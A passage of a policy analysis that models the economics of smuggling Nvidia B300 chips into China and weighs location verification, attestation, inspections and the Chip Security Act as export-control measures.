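| Mid-2026 | B300 | $1.1 million | $400,000 to $550,000 | $69,000 to $88,000 |
| October 2026 | B300 | About $2.4 million | $550,000 | $235,000 |
| Late November 2026 | B300 | $3 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | $300,000 to $363,000 |

The premium rose more than thirtyfold in about a year, but the latest value is the least certain. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), a blog post relaying the South China Morning Post, puts US prices at $770,000 to $1.2 million, which would reduce the premium to between $225,000 and $280,000. These are asking prices, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* warns that many sellers may be middlemen or scammers.

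A smuggler also doesn't keep the whole premium. Each middleman who helps close a sale takes a share, and the people who move the hardware pay for freight, storage and false papers. Caijing followed a broker who went to a Shenzhen hotel after hearing that the owner of some B300s was staying there. He found 40 or 50 other brokers waiting, and after two months he had not closed a sale.

Enforcement partly explains the rise. Reuters' sources linked April's scarcity to the prosecution of Super Micro's co-founder in March. In November the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to large groups of chips in foreign data centres, and Nvidia reportedly asked manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Buyers who could no longer rent chips abroad had more reason to buy them in China.

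### When diversion pays

A smuggler profits from getting round a location check when

*V* > *F*/*n* + *a* + *p* × *H*

where *V* is the premium per chip after ordinary expenses, *F* the one-off cost of developing an attack, *n* the number of chips moved with it, *a* the attack cost for each chip, *p* the chance of being caught and *H* the loss per chip if that happens. The loss can include the chip, a fine, a prison term and future business.

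The share of chips customs must seize to wipe out a smuggler's profit depends strongly on the premium. A smuggler whose chip is seized loses what he paid for it and the premium he expected. In late 2025, a B300 cost about $62,500 in the United States and sold for about $71,000 in China, so losing one chip in eight would have wiped out the profit. In late November 2026, it cost $75,000 and sold for $375,000, so customs would have had to seize four chips in five to do the same.

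With location verification, a regulator usually learns that a chip has been moved only after it has reached its destination, so the defence relies on fines, arrests and refused orders rather than seizure. Hao Global faces a maximum penalty of twice its gross gain. A fine of that size deters a company that cares only about money if the chance of paying it is above 50%. If only a quarter of smuggling is discovered, the expected fine is at most half the gain, and probably much less, because many cases that journalists uncover never lead to a fine. The US government says it has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, which is few for a trade of this size.

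A check that exposed most diversion could therefore make fines a real deterrent for companies within reach of US courts. It would do less to a shell company with no assets, where its main effect would be to reduce *n*. Suppose a convincing shell costs $200,000 to set up. If it can buy 2,000 chips before anyone becomes suspicious, the set-up adds $100 per chip. If the vendor refuses further sales after the first 200 chips stop reporting, the set-up adds $1,000 per chip. A vendor could raise that figure further by keeping a new customer's first order small until the chips have reported for a while.

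The premium can change, although the formula treats it as fixed. If a new defence drives out half the smugglers, the price in China will rise and those who remain may well earn more per chip. Smuggling would continue, but fewer chips should get through.

### One attack for every chip, or one attack per chip

A smuggling network that wants to move 100,000 chips, somewhat more than the alleged Super Micro total, might pay $10 million to develop a class break, or it might have to spend $2,000 on laboratory work for each chip. Both prices are assumptions, as are the table's higher prices for stronger defences, where the vendor has made each attack five times as expensive.

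| Attack | One-off cost | Cost for each chip | Total | Added cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class break | $10 million | Almost nothing | $10 million | $100 |
| Class break, five times harder | $50 million | Almost nothing | $50 million | $500 |
| Laboratory work | Ignored | $2,000 | $200 million | $2,000 |
| Laboratory work, five times harder | Ignored | $10,000 | $1 billion | $10,000 |

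If all the chips share one secret, its physical protection has to withstand a $200 million attack to match separate keys that each take modest laboratory work to extract. For a million chips, it would have to withstand a $2 billion attack. With separate keys, the attacker's total cost rises automatically with the number of chips. A vendor with a limited budget should therefore make sure that breaking one chip does not help with the next before it spends money on making any single chip harder to open.

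Each Nvidia chip already has its own attestation key, but the chips share firmware and any flaws in it. Nvidia also has a key that it uses to certify genuine chips. Someone who stole that key could certify chips that don't exist, and no protection built into individual chips would prevent this.

At late November 2026 prices, even $10,000 per chip is only about 3% of the premium, so cost alone would not stop the network. The time needed for laboratory work might, unless the network finds a class break, which would not require such work on every chip. If a skilled team needs one day per chip and works 250 days a year, 100,000 chips will take 400 team-years. Such specialists are scarce, and hiring dozens of teams would make it difficult to stay undetected.

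If the work destroys one chip in ten and a replacement costs $69,000, the losses add about $7,600 to the cost of each success.

### The rule applied to each attacker

A gray-market smuggler would almost certainly let his chips stop responding to location checks, which requires no spending on attack development. Repeated attestation would then make his next order harder to place, if a registry lists the chips he bought. To keep ordering under the same name, he would have to fake the chips' location, and landmarks defeat the cheap ways of doing this. PUFs and tamper-resistant packaging would not raise his costs.

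A smuggler's customers may be careless too. A firm called Lava found 32 B300s in China Telecom's network because Nvidia's monitoring software was running there and outsiders could reach it, though Lava could not determine where the machines physically were. Somebody had evidently installed restricted chips without hiding the software that identified them. An attestation agent left running in the same way would have reported the chips to the vendor. Buyers would probably become more careful once such reports had consequences.

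Hardening can make the attack unprofitable for an organised network, but only at some premiums. If ordinary engineers can extract the keys, for $1 million in development and $100 per chip, a network that wants all 5,000 of its chips to keep passing verification pays $300 per chip. That would have been worthwhile at every premium in the price table. If a hardened block forces the network to pay for laboratory work at $2,000 per chip and to lose one chip in ten, the cost rises to about $9,600 per chip. The attack would then have been unprofitable in late 2025, when the premium was about $9,000. The same cost would have been a sixth of the premium in April 2026 and about 3% of it by late November.

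Like the smuggler, the network can let its chips stop reporting their location and open another shell company. It will do this whenever a new shell company costs less than attacking the hardware. Expensive tamper-resistant packaging is therefore wasted if the vendor still sells large orders to customers it barely knows.

A state service wants computing power, so *V* in the rule should be the value of that power to the state, which may be far above the market premium. The service hardly cares about the chance of being caught. If it keeps the chips offline, none of the measures adds to the cost of using them, although the company that bought them may lose its supplier. The state entries in the next table assume instead that the service wants its chips to keep passing the check, for instance to protect a useful front company.

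"Stopped" means the attacker cannot realistically fake a passing result with the resources at his tier. "Made dearer" means he can still succeed but must pay more or move fewer chips.

| Measure | Gray-market smuggler | Organised network | State service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attestation, with a registry | Made dearer. He loses each shell company sooner (inferred from the cases; no field trial) | Made dearer. Dummy servers cannot sign (follows from the design; no field trial) | Made dearer at most. It can steal keys (key theft shown on server processors, not on AI chips) |
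| Redundant landmarks | Stopped. VPNs only added delay (Sheng and colleagues, eight machines) | Made dearer. It must corrupt several landmarks (proof, and a test with 2% corrupt) or lease fast lines | Made dearer. It can do both on a larger scale (inferred) |
| SRAM PUF | Unaffected. He does not extract keys (none of the known cases mentions it) | Made dearer. It has to attack a running chip (follows from the design) | Made dearer. Researchers cloned one in a laboratory in 2013 |
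| Hardened security block | Unaffected, for the same reason | Made dearer. It needs laboratory work on each chip (inferred; no public test on an AI chip) | Made dearer by an unknown amount (no public test) |
| Sealed enclosure | Unaffected. He can sell a sealed unit | Made dearer. It risks losing keys or chips (seven attack tests by Immler and colleagues on small covers) | Made dearer by an unknown amount (no test at a state's level of effort) |

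Only one entry is marked “stopped”, based on a test of eight ordinary machines. The physics behind it is strong, so a different result from a larger test would be surprising. The packaging entries are much less certain. Nobody has yet tested the design on an AI accelerator, so these entries assume it would work about as well as similar designs have worked elsewhere.

### When a capable group sells its method

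The table lists the three attackers separately, but they can trade with each other. Suppose a well-funded group spends $10 million on a class break and sells it as a finished tool to 50 brokers at $300,000 each, for a profit of $5 million. A broker who moves 500 chips pays $600 per chip, well below any premium in the price table, and needs only enough skill to follow instructions. The tool moves him from the left-hand column of the table to the middle one, or even to the right.

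Such a tool could spread through the sellers, brokers and encrypted chat groups already in the market for smuggled chips. A state might also give away its method to get more chips into the country. No public case shows either happening, which is unsurprising because there is currently no location check to defeat.

An attack that needs a laboratory is much harder to sell than one that can be sent as a file, because customers have to ship their chips to the attackers. Each shipment costs money and leaves a trail, and the laboratory can handle only so many chips a week. If every chip has its own key, the attackers have to work on each chip separately, which makes the attack more expensive and limits its spread.

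A patch shortens the useful life of a tool that depends on a firmware flaw. Suppose the 100,000 chips would have moved evenly over five years, but the vendor finds and fixes the flaw after three months. Only 5,000 chips move in that time, so the $10 million comes to $2,000 per chip, as much as the laboratory work. The verifier can then require the new firmware, and diverted chips that cannot prove they have it begin to fail verification. However, a patch doesn't help if the tool has already copied the chips' keys. Some flaws are in the silicon, and the vendor can fix those only in its next chip.

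The vendor first has to learn that the tool exists, and selling it widely makes that more likely. If each of 50 buyers has a 5% chance of leaking the secret in a year, the chance that at least one does is 92%. CNAS recommends paying whistleblowers who report export violations, based on the US financial regulator's scheme, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalty. A broker with one small shipment could earn more from a share of a large penalty than from the smuggling.

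Once the vendor knows which keys the tool has copied, it can revoke them without affecting anyone else. If the whole fleet shared one secret and thieves stole it, the vendor would have to either cut off every honest customer or keep accepting forgeries.

A central registry can help find the copies. If two devices answer as the same chip from different places, at least one is false. The registry can also flag a chip that still answers after its owner reported it scrapped, or a site where more chips answer than the owner registered. A careful smuggler avoids the duplicate alarm by never connecting the original, so only the copy in the permitted country responds.

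The random return requests that Avellar and Grunewald suggest could still catch a smuggler who has copied his chips' keys, because he would have to produce the chips themselves. Owners would ship the requested chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, and BIS could lend them spares during the inspection. Suppose an owner has diverted 1,000 of his 10,000 chips and uses copied keys to answer for them. Each random request has a 10% chance of naming a missing chip, so 44 requests would give a 99% chance of naming at least one. He could send a replica or a different GPU with a forged serial number, so the staff would need to power up the chip and have it attest. They would also have to check that the answer comes from inside the building, since the copy would still be running elsewhere.

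## Whether stopping smugglers is worth it when states can still get through

A location check that stops smugglers but not states can still be worth paying for if the harm depends on how many chips reach China. It is worth much less if most of the harm comes from the first few hundred chips. The two sides also disagree about facts, including how much smuggling there is and what buyers would do if it became harder.

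### Leads for a small agency

The strongest argument for a modest check is that known smugglers have relied on false papers, shell companies and dummy servers, not on laboratories. Newer cases look similar. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man they accuse of sending servers worth over $300 million to China using paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore.

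Supporters of location verification don't claim that it would stop everyone. IAPS expects it to dissuade most adversaries from trying to hide a chip's location. It also thinks a central registry would make faking locations on a large scale impractical for most non-state attackers. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a method is useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even when evasion remains possible.

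*Tracking AI Chips*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, takes a similar view. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, said in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that preventing all smuggling would be impossible, and that enforcement should aim to detect and disrupt the large rings. He said location checks would help by giving investigators leads and raising smugglers' costs, though he called the size of the deterrent effect unknowable.

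Location checks may matter more for the leads they give investigators than for the smuggling they deter. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters in 2025 that BIS has "no idea" which exported chips it should investigate first. The checks would separate the chips that are very likely where they should be from the rest.

Location checks could help regulators choose which chips to inspect. As a rough example, suppose smugglers have diverted 3% of a fleet of one million chips, 80% of the diverted chips fail the check or don't respond, and 1% of legitimate chips also fail. The regulator then has a list of 24,000 diverted chips and 9,700 legitimate ones, so 71% of the chips on the list are diverted, compared with 3% of chips chosen at random. If only 0.5% of the fleet is diverted, 29% of the chips on the list are diverted, which is still 57 times the share in the whole fleet.

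The real improvement would be smaller, because BIS already uses tips, trade data, intelligence and companies' own disclosures rather than choosing at random. The list would also be less useful if chips that had not been diverted failed more often. Sheng and colleagues measured a 5% failure rate on ordinary internet connections. At that rate, if smugglers had taken 3% of the fleet, 33% of the chips on the list would be diverted ones.

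Someone also has to follow up on the leads that location checks produce. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions, and it seems they can't. US prosecutors have brought few smuggling cases, and more leads won't give them more staff. But a vendor can refuse a suspect's next order without waiting for a prosecution, and location checks would probably have most of their effect this way.

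### The price of each chip stopped

Repeated attestation and a landmark network would together cost about $37 to $87 per chip over five years, or $37 million to $87 million for a fleet of one million. The benefit depends on how many chips smugglers would otherwise divert and what share of those diversions the check would prevent. The table uses two values for each. The diversion rates come from Nvidia, which puts the diversion found in recent court cases at just under 0.5% of controlled products, and Epoch AI, whose median estimate is that 3% of the world's AI computing power is smuggled. Neither figure is exactly the share of exported chips that smugglers divert. The prevention rates are assumptions.

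| Share diverted without the check | Share of diversion prevented | Chips stopped | Cost per chip stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% | 1,000 | $37,000 to $87,000 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 2,500 | $15,000 to $35,000 |
| 3% | 20% | 6,000 | $6,000 to $15,000 |
| 3% | 50% | 15,000 | $2,500 to $6,000 |

In late November 2026, sellers were asking Chinese buyers to pay at least $225,000 more for a B300 than it cost in the United States. Stopping a chip would cost less than half of that premium, even on the least favourable assumptions. The premium measures what a chip is worth to the buyer, not the harm to the United States, but a government that considers the controls worthwhile at all should find the cost of stopping a chip acceptable. The comparison was less favourable in late 2025, when the premium was about $9,000.

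### Buyers who have other options

A determined state can probably still get small numbers of chips. Critics argue that such a state is the buyer who matters most and will get its chips anyway, but to get large numbers it has to buy from the same resellers as everyone else and move the same heavy servers. Its laboratories may be able to extract an attestation key, but that skill doesn't help it place a $500 million order. If the chips stop reporting their location after delivery, the state loses the use of the company that bought them, just as a broker would.

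A state could respond by setting up better front companies than any broker can afford. Nobody outside the governments concerned knows whether China would do this if the brokers failed, or how many chips it could get that way.

Buyers can also rent chips. Tests by the research group UnemploymentLabs suggest that several Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3.1, were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. Training starts from random numbers, and the way a GPU generates them depends on how many processing blocks it has, which leaves a detectable pattern in the finished model. The pattern doesn't show where the chips were, and some may have been smuggled. But Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told Hindustan Times that renting had been a key route to chips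 for Chinese laboratories (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*). He cited a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand.

Chips in a Thai data centre would pass a daily location check no matter who was using them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly objects that a GPU in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or might belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

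The United States has since tried to close this route. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China access to computing power above a threshold. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses to classify chips, or about 760 H100s at roughly 15,800 units each. The rule can apply to several linked data centres together, and to chips already installed if their use changes.

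If BIS enforces this rule well, some Chinese companies that used to rent chips will look for smuggled ones instead, making a check on smuggling more useful. They will keep renting if enforcement is poor, and a location check will not affect them. Location data cannot show who is using a chip, but BIS could use it to identify which data centres hold enough chips to be worth auditing.

China's own chips are another alternative. Responding to the discovery of B300s on a Chinese network, Nvidia called the diversion found in court cases “a drop in the bucket compared to the ocean of domestic compute” in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's median estimate that smuggled chips make up a third of China's AI computing power. Before buyers found replacements, preventing a fifth of smuggling would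 cut China's total by about 7% if Epoch AI is right, or by 0.6% if smuggled chips are only 3% of the total.

Domestic supply can also come through front companies. CSIS reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC this way. A registry of exported Nvidia chips would not include them.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that any single point of control will be circumvented, and that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a fast-growing grey market have already undermined the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint. This is a good reason not to rely on export controls alone, but a weaker reason to reject a cheap improvement to them, since the controls will probably stay in place with or without location checks.

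### False assurance and honest customers

A weak check could do harm if officials trusted it too much. IAPS hopes location verification would reduce the need to ban exports to whole countries. If BIS licensed more sales because the chips would report their location, a buyer who could fake the reports might get chips they would otherwise have been refused.

In the earlier example, 3% of chips were diverted and a fifth of those passed the check, so about 0.6% of all passing chips would be diverted. A pass would therefore be useful evidence on average. But most of the diverted chips that passed would belong to attackers with the resources to fake a reply, and these are the attackers BIS should worry about most. A pass should therefore count for more when the customer is a small reseller than when it is a company with links to a foreign military. Occasionally inspecting sites that always pass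 would also help to catch fakes and estimate how common they are.

Tech Policy Press argues that honest companies would bear the costs while skilled networks evaded the checks. The direct cost is small, under 0.3% of the price of a $30,000 chip, but honest customers would also have to deal with false alarms. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that location verification could instead lower the burden of compliance, because owners could use it to prove that nobody had diverted their chips. That could happen if the regulator, BIS, accepts location reports in place of some paperwork or site visits. If BIS adds the reports to everything it already requires, honest companies will pay more.

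Trials could settle some of these questions. A year of checks on a large fleet would show how many chips fail the check despite being where they should be, and how much staff time it takes to investigate alarms. A trial would reveal less about how smugglers adapt, because a company planning to divert chips would not volunteer for one.

### When a few chips are enough

Partial protection works poorly when the feared use needs few chips. Suppose smugglers would otherwise move 30,000 chips and the check stops 80% of them, leaving 6,000. The loss would hinder a company that wanted to train a very large model, but a laboratory that wanted 64 chips could still get them easily.

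A much stronger check makes little difference to that laboratory. If each attempted shipment has an 80% chance of being stopped, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 89%. Raising the chance of stopping each shipment to 99% reduces this to about 10%, but with 100 attempts it rises to 63%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is roughly right if each uses a different supplier and shell company.

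Small purchases of this kind already happen. C4ADS found Chinese universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips, and most of these buyers had defence ties. Location checks cannot realistically prevent purchases that small. They are better suited to slowing the build-up of large clusters, which require thousands of chips and force the buyer to keep finding new suppliers as old ones lose access.

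Dangerous uses may also come to require fewer chips. Chatham House points out that smaller models are becoming more valuable for specific uses, even without training on the largest or most advanced clusters. If that continues, a check that reduces the number of smuggled chips will protect against fewer of the uses that worry governments.

Partial protection can also fail when software automatically disables any chip that fails the check. In the first example, investigators can clear the 9,700 honest chips before anyone suffers much, but automatic shutdown would disable all of them along with the diverted ones. Someone could then hurt a rival, or an entire country's AI companies, by flooding the landmarks with traffic.

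Automatic shutdown would also give smugglers a reason to attack the chip. A chip that stops replying to location checks currently keeps working, so smugglers can simply let it stop. If failing to reply meant shutdown, every smuggled chip would have to keep passing the check, and a tool for faking replies would be worth almost as much as the chip. Customers would then pay for the laboratory work that is unnecessary today. A cheap check might therefore be reliable enough to produce leads but not to control whether chips run.

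IAPS compares remote attestation to the registers that mobile networks use to block stolen phones. A stolen phone can't make calls if the network refuses to serve it, but an AI chip can train a model without any outside service. A regulator could therefore block the chip only through a mechanism inside it, which the owner can take their time attacking.

### Treaties between states

Governments might one day use similar checks to verify international agreements of the kind Baker and colleagues consider, such as a limit on how much computing power a country may use for training. Verifying such an agreement may involve some of the same technology as export enforcement, but the technology would have to meet a much higher standard.

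Location verification that stops smugglers but not states can still be useful for export controls, because a regulator can count it as a success if smuggling falls by half. Treaty verification has to catch states too, because the suspected cheat is the other state and a single hidden cluster may be enough to break the agreement. That state controls the buildings, the telephone companies and the staff, and can spend years on an attack.

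A registry of exported chips would also leave out the chips a country makes for itself. As a warning, Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency's heavy reliance on routine inspections of individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to use a much wider range of information about each country. Daily location checks on registered chips could miss hidden chips in the same way, because they would cover only what a state had declared.

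Trust in the keys is a problem too. Nvidia makes the attestation keys and certifies which chips are genuine. BIS can accept that because Nvidia is an American company under its jurisdiction. China would have to worry that Nvidia, under pressure from Washington, might certify chips that don't exist or make genuine ones appear to fail. A treaty would probably need hardware that both sides had helped design or could at least examine.

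States that sign a treaty can at least agree to admit each other's inspectors, so they would not have to rely on chip security alone.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using export controls to test methods for future agreements. This would be a good way to learn how often honest chips fail, how to run a registry and what landmarks really cost. It would be a much less useful way to learn whether the checks withstand a state, because if a state had found a way to fake the replies, the results would look the same as if nobody had cheated.

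### Inspections, video and returned chips

Location verification also has simpler alternatives, some of which BIS already uses. CSET assessed physical inspections, video inspections, inspections by mail, inventory software and three kinds of remote location check. It asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise said that only physical inspections and ping-based checks currently meet all four criteria, and that all the others fall short on security.

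| Method | Cost | Main risk of deception | Avellar and Grunewald's rating | Meets CSET's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | High; needs travel and trained staff | Dummy servers, impostors or corrupt inspectors | High | Yes |
| Video inspection | Lower than a visit | Fake or staged video | Medium | No |
| Random chip returns | No inspector travel, but needs secure storage and trained staff | Replicas, swapped serial numbers or chips rushed back from abroad | High | No, if counted as mail-in inspection |
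| Ping-based check | Low per chip once the network exists | Stolen keys, fast private lines or corrupt landmarks | High | Yes |

Physical inspections depend on trustworthy inspectors. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* (2026) reports that checks on Nvidia's high-end servers often fall to local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, who have an incentive to keep selling. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend independent auditors accredited by BIS, but no accreditation system exists yet. Inspectors also need a reliable list of the chips that should be on site, because without one they can confirm that a building contains GPUs but may not notice that 500 are missing.

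Cost limits how many visits BIS can make. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even the full amount would not fully close its resource gap. They would therefore reserve visits for high-risk exports and for sites that other methods have flagged.

Video is cheaper but easier to fake. Someone could replace a live feed with one generated by AI, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest encrypted streams that the auditor controls, cameras with their own signing keys, and random requests such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack. If the cameras are permanent, each should be in view of another that would record any tampering. These precautions help show that the video is live and comes from the right camera, but a convincing dummy server would still mislead the auditor unless the server also had to attest.

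The two assessments differ mainly on random returns. Avellar and Grunewald rate them highly because the inspector can examine the chip itself, while CSET rejects inspections by mail on security grounds. The deadline may be one weakness, since an owner gets 24 to 48 hours to deliver the chip and a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes only a few hours. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established shipping company, to make it harder to send a chip from the wrong country. But the owner could have someone carry it to Singapore first and ship it from there.

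This trick would work only if few of the requested chips were missing. If an owner had diverted 1,000 of 10,000 chips, 44 random requests would include about four of the missing ones, which one courier could probably carry. With 440 requests, the owner would have to retrieve about 44 chips in two days, taking several servers in China out of service. Larger batches therefore make returns more secure, but they also disrupt honest owners more and require more storage and staff at embassies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

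CSET also compared the cost-effectiveness of the two methods that met its criteria, physical inspections and ping-based checks. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in every one, ping-based checks would detect at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. This doesn't show that pings are the cheapest method, because CSET compared only those two and measured detections per dollar, not total cost.

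The number of scenarios also makes the result look stronger than it is, because all ten million are combinations of assumptions run through one model, not observations. Still, the result is plausible. Once a landmark network exists, another ping costs almost nothing, while each visit costs about as much as the one before it. Pings would lose that advantage only if they missed a very large share of diverted chips, which could happen if a class break let smugglers fake replies cheaply.

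Feldgoise also said that ping-based checks have serious limitations and that inspections usefully supplement them, particularly for following up suspicious results. Avellar and Grunewald recommend much the same arrangement, with continuous pings, occasional confirmation by video, and visits from inspectors when something looks wrong.

### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on 26 March 2026. The bill calls for location verification techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, but does not specify any. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, says companies could use periodic on-site audits for data centres without an internet connection. According to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, the bill's definition covers physical checks as well as software.

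This flexibility is sensible for air-gapped sites, but it could let a vendor choose a cheap method that is easy to fool. CSET advises BIS to accept any method that passes all four of CSET's tests, which would limit this risk. Much would therefore depend on the rules BIS wrote after the bill became law.

The bill also states that it does not require a kill switch or geofencing. Vendors would not have to shut down chips that fail verification, so the law by itself would not increase the incentive to attack chips as much as automatic shutdown would. The bill also calls for a study of further security mechanisms and their costs. That study would be the natural place to consider PUFs, hardened security blocks and sealed enclosures, because evidence on how they would perform in AI chips is still limited.

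For recent chips at least, the working H100 prototype and Nvidia's own software already answer part of the Semiconductor Industry Association's objection that a feasibility review should come before any legislation. A review could still show how often chips that haven't been smuggled fail verification, but BIS could learn that by starting with a limited group of exporters and publishing the results.

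Nvidia's position is less clear. In 2025 Transformer described the company as reluctant to endorse the bill. *NVIDIA*, an article on the Greek site Techblog (Βλαχάκης, 2026), reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, says Nvidia told him privately that it can track its chips. This is only Foster's account, and he has long campaigned for location verification, but it is consistent with Nvidia's public statement that software-based checks are technically feasible. The dispute now seems to be more about whether the law should require the system than about whether Nvidia can build it.

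Foster has also wanted to go further than the Chip Security Act. Reuters reported in 2025 that he planned a bill to track exported chips and stop them from starting up without a valid licence. Blocking startup would make smuggled chips less useful, which location reports alone cannot do, but it would require stronger hardware protection and very low error rates, which reporting does not need.

The Chip Security Act was still a proposal at the end of October 2026. Meanwhile, BIS has restricted remote access through its own rule, and Nvidia is requiring some foreign cloud companies to use its monitoring software. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA will Einsatzorte und Cloud-Zugriffe stärker kontrollieren* reports that Nvidia also supports writing the remote-access restrictions into law.

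A change in trade policy could affect smuggling more than any of these measures. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them more strictly, with a middle path more likely than either. If Washington agreed to let China buy more advanced chips legally, the premium on smuggled ones would fall, and location checks would have less smuggling to prevent.
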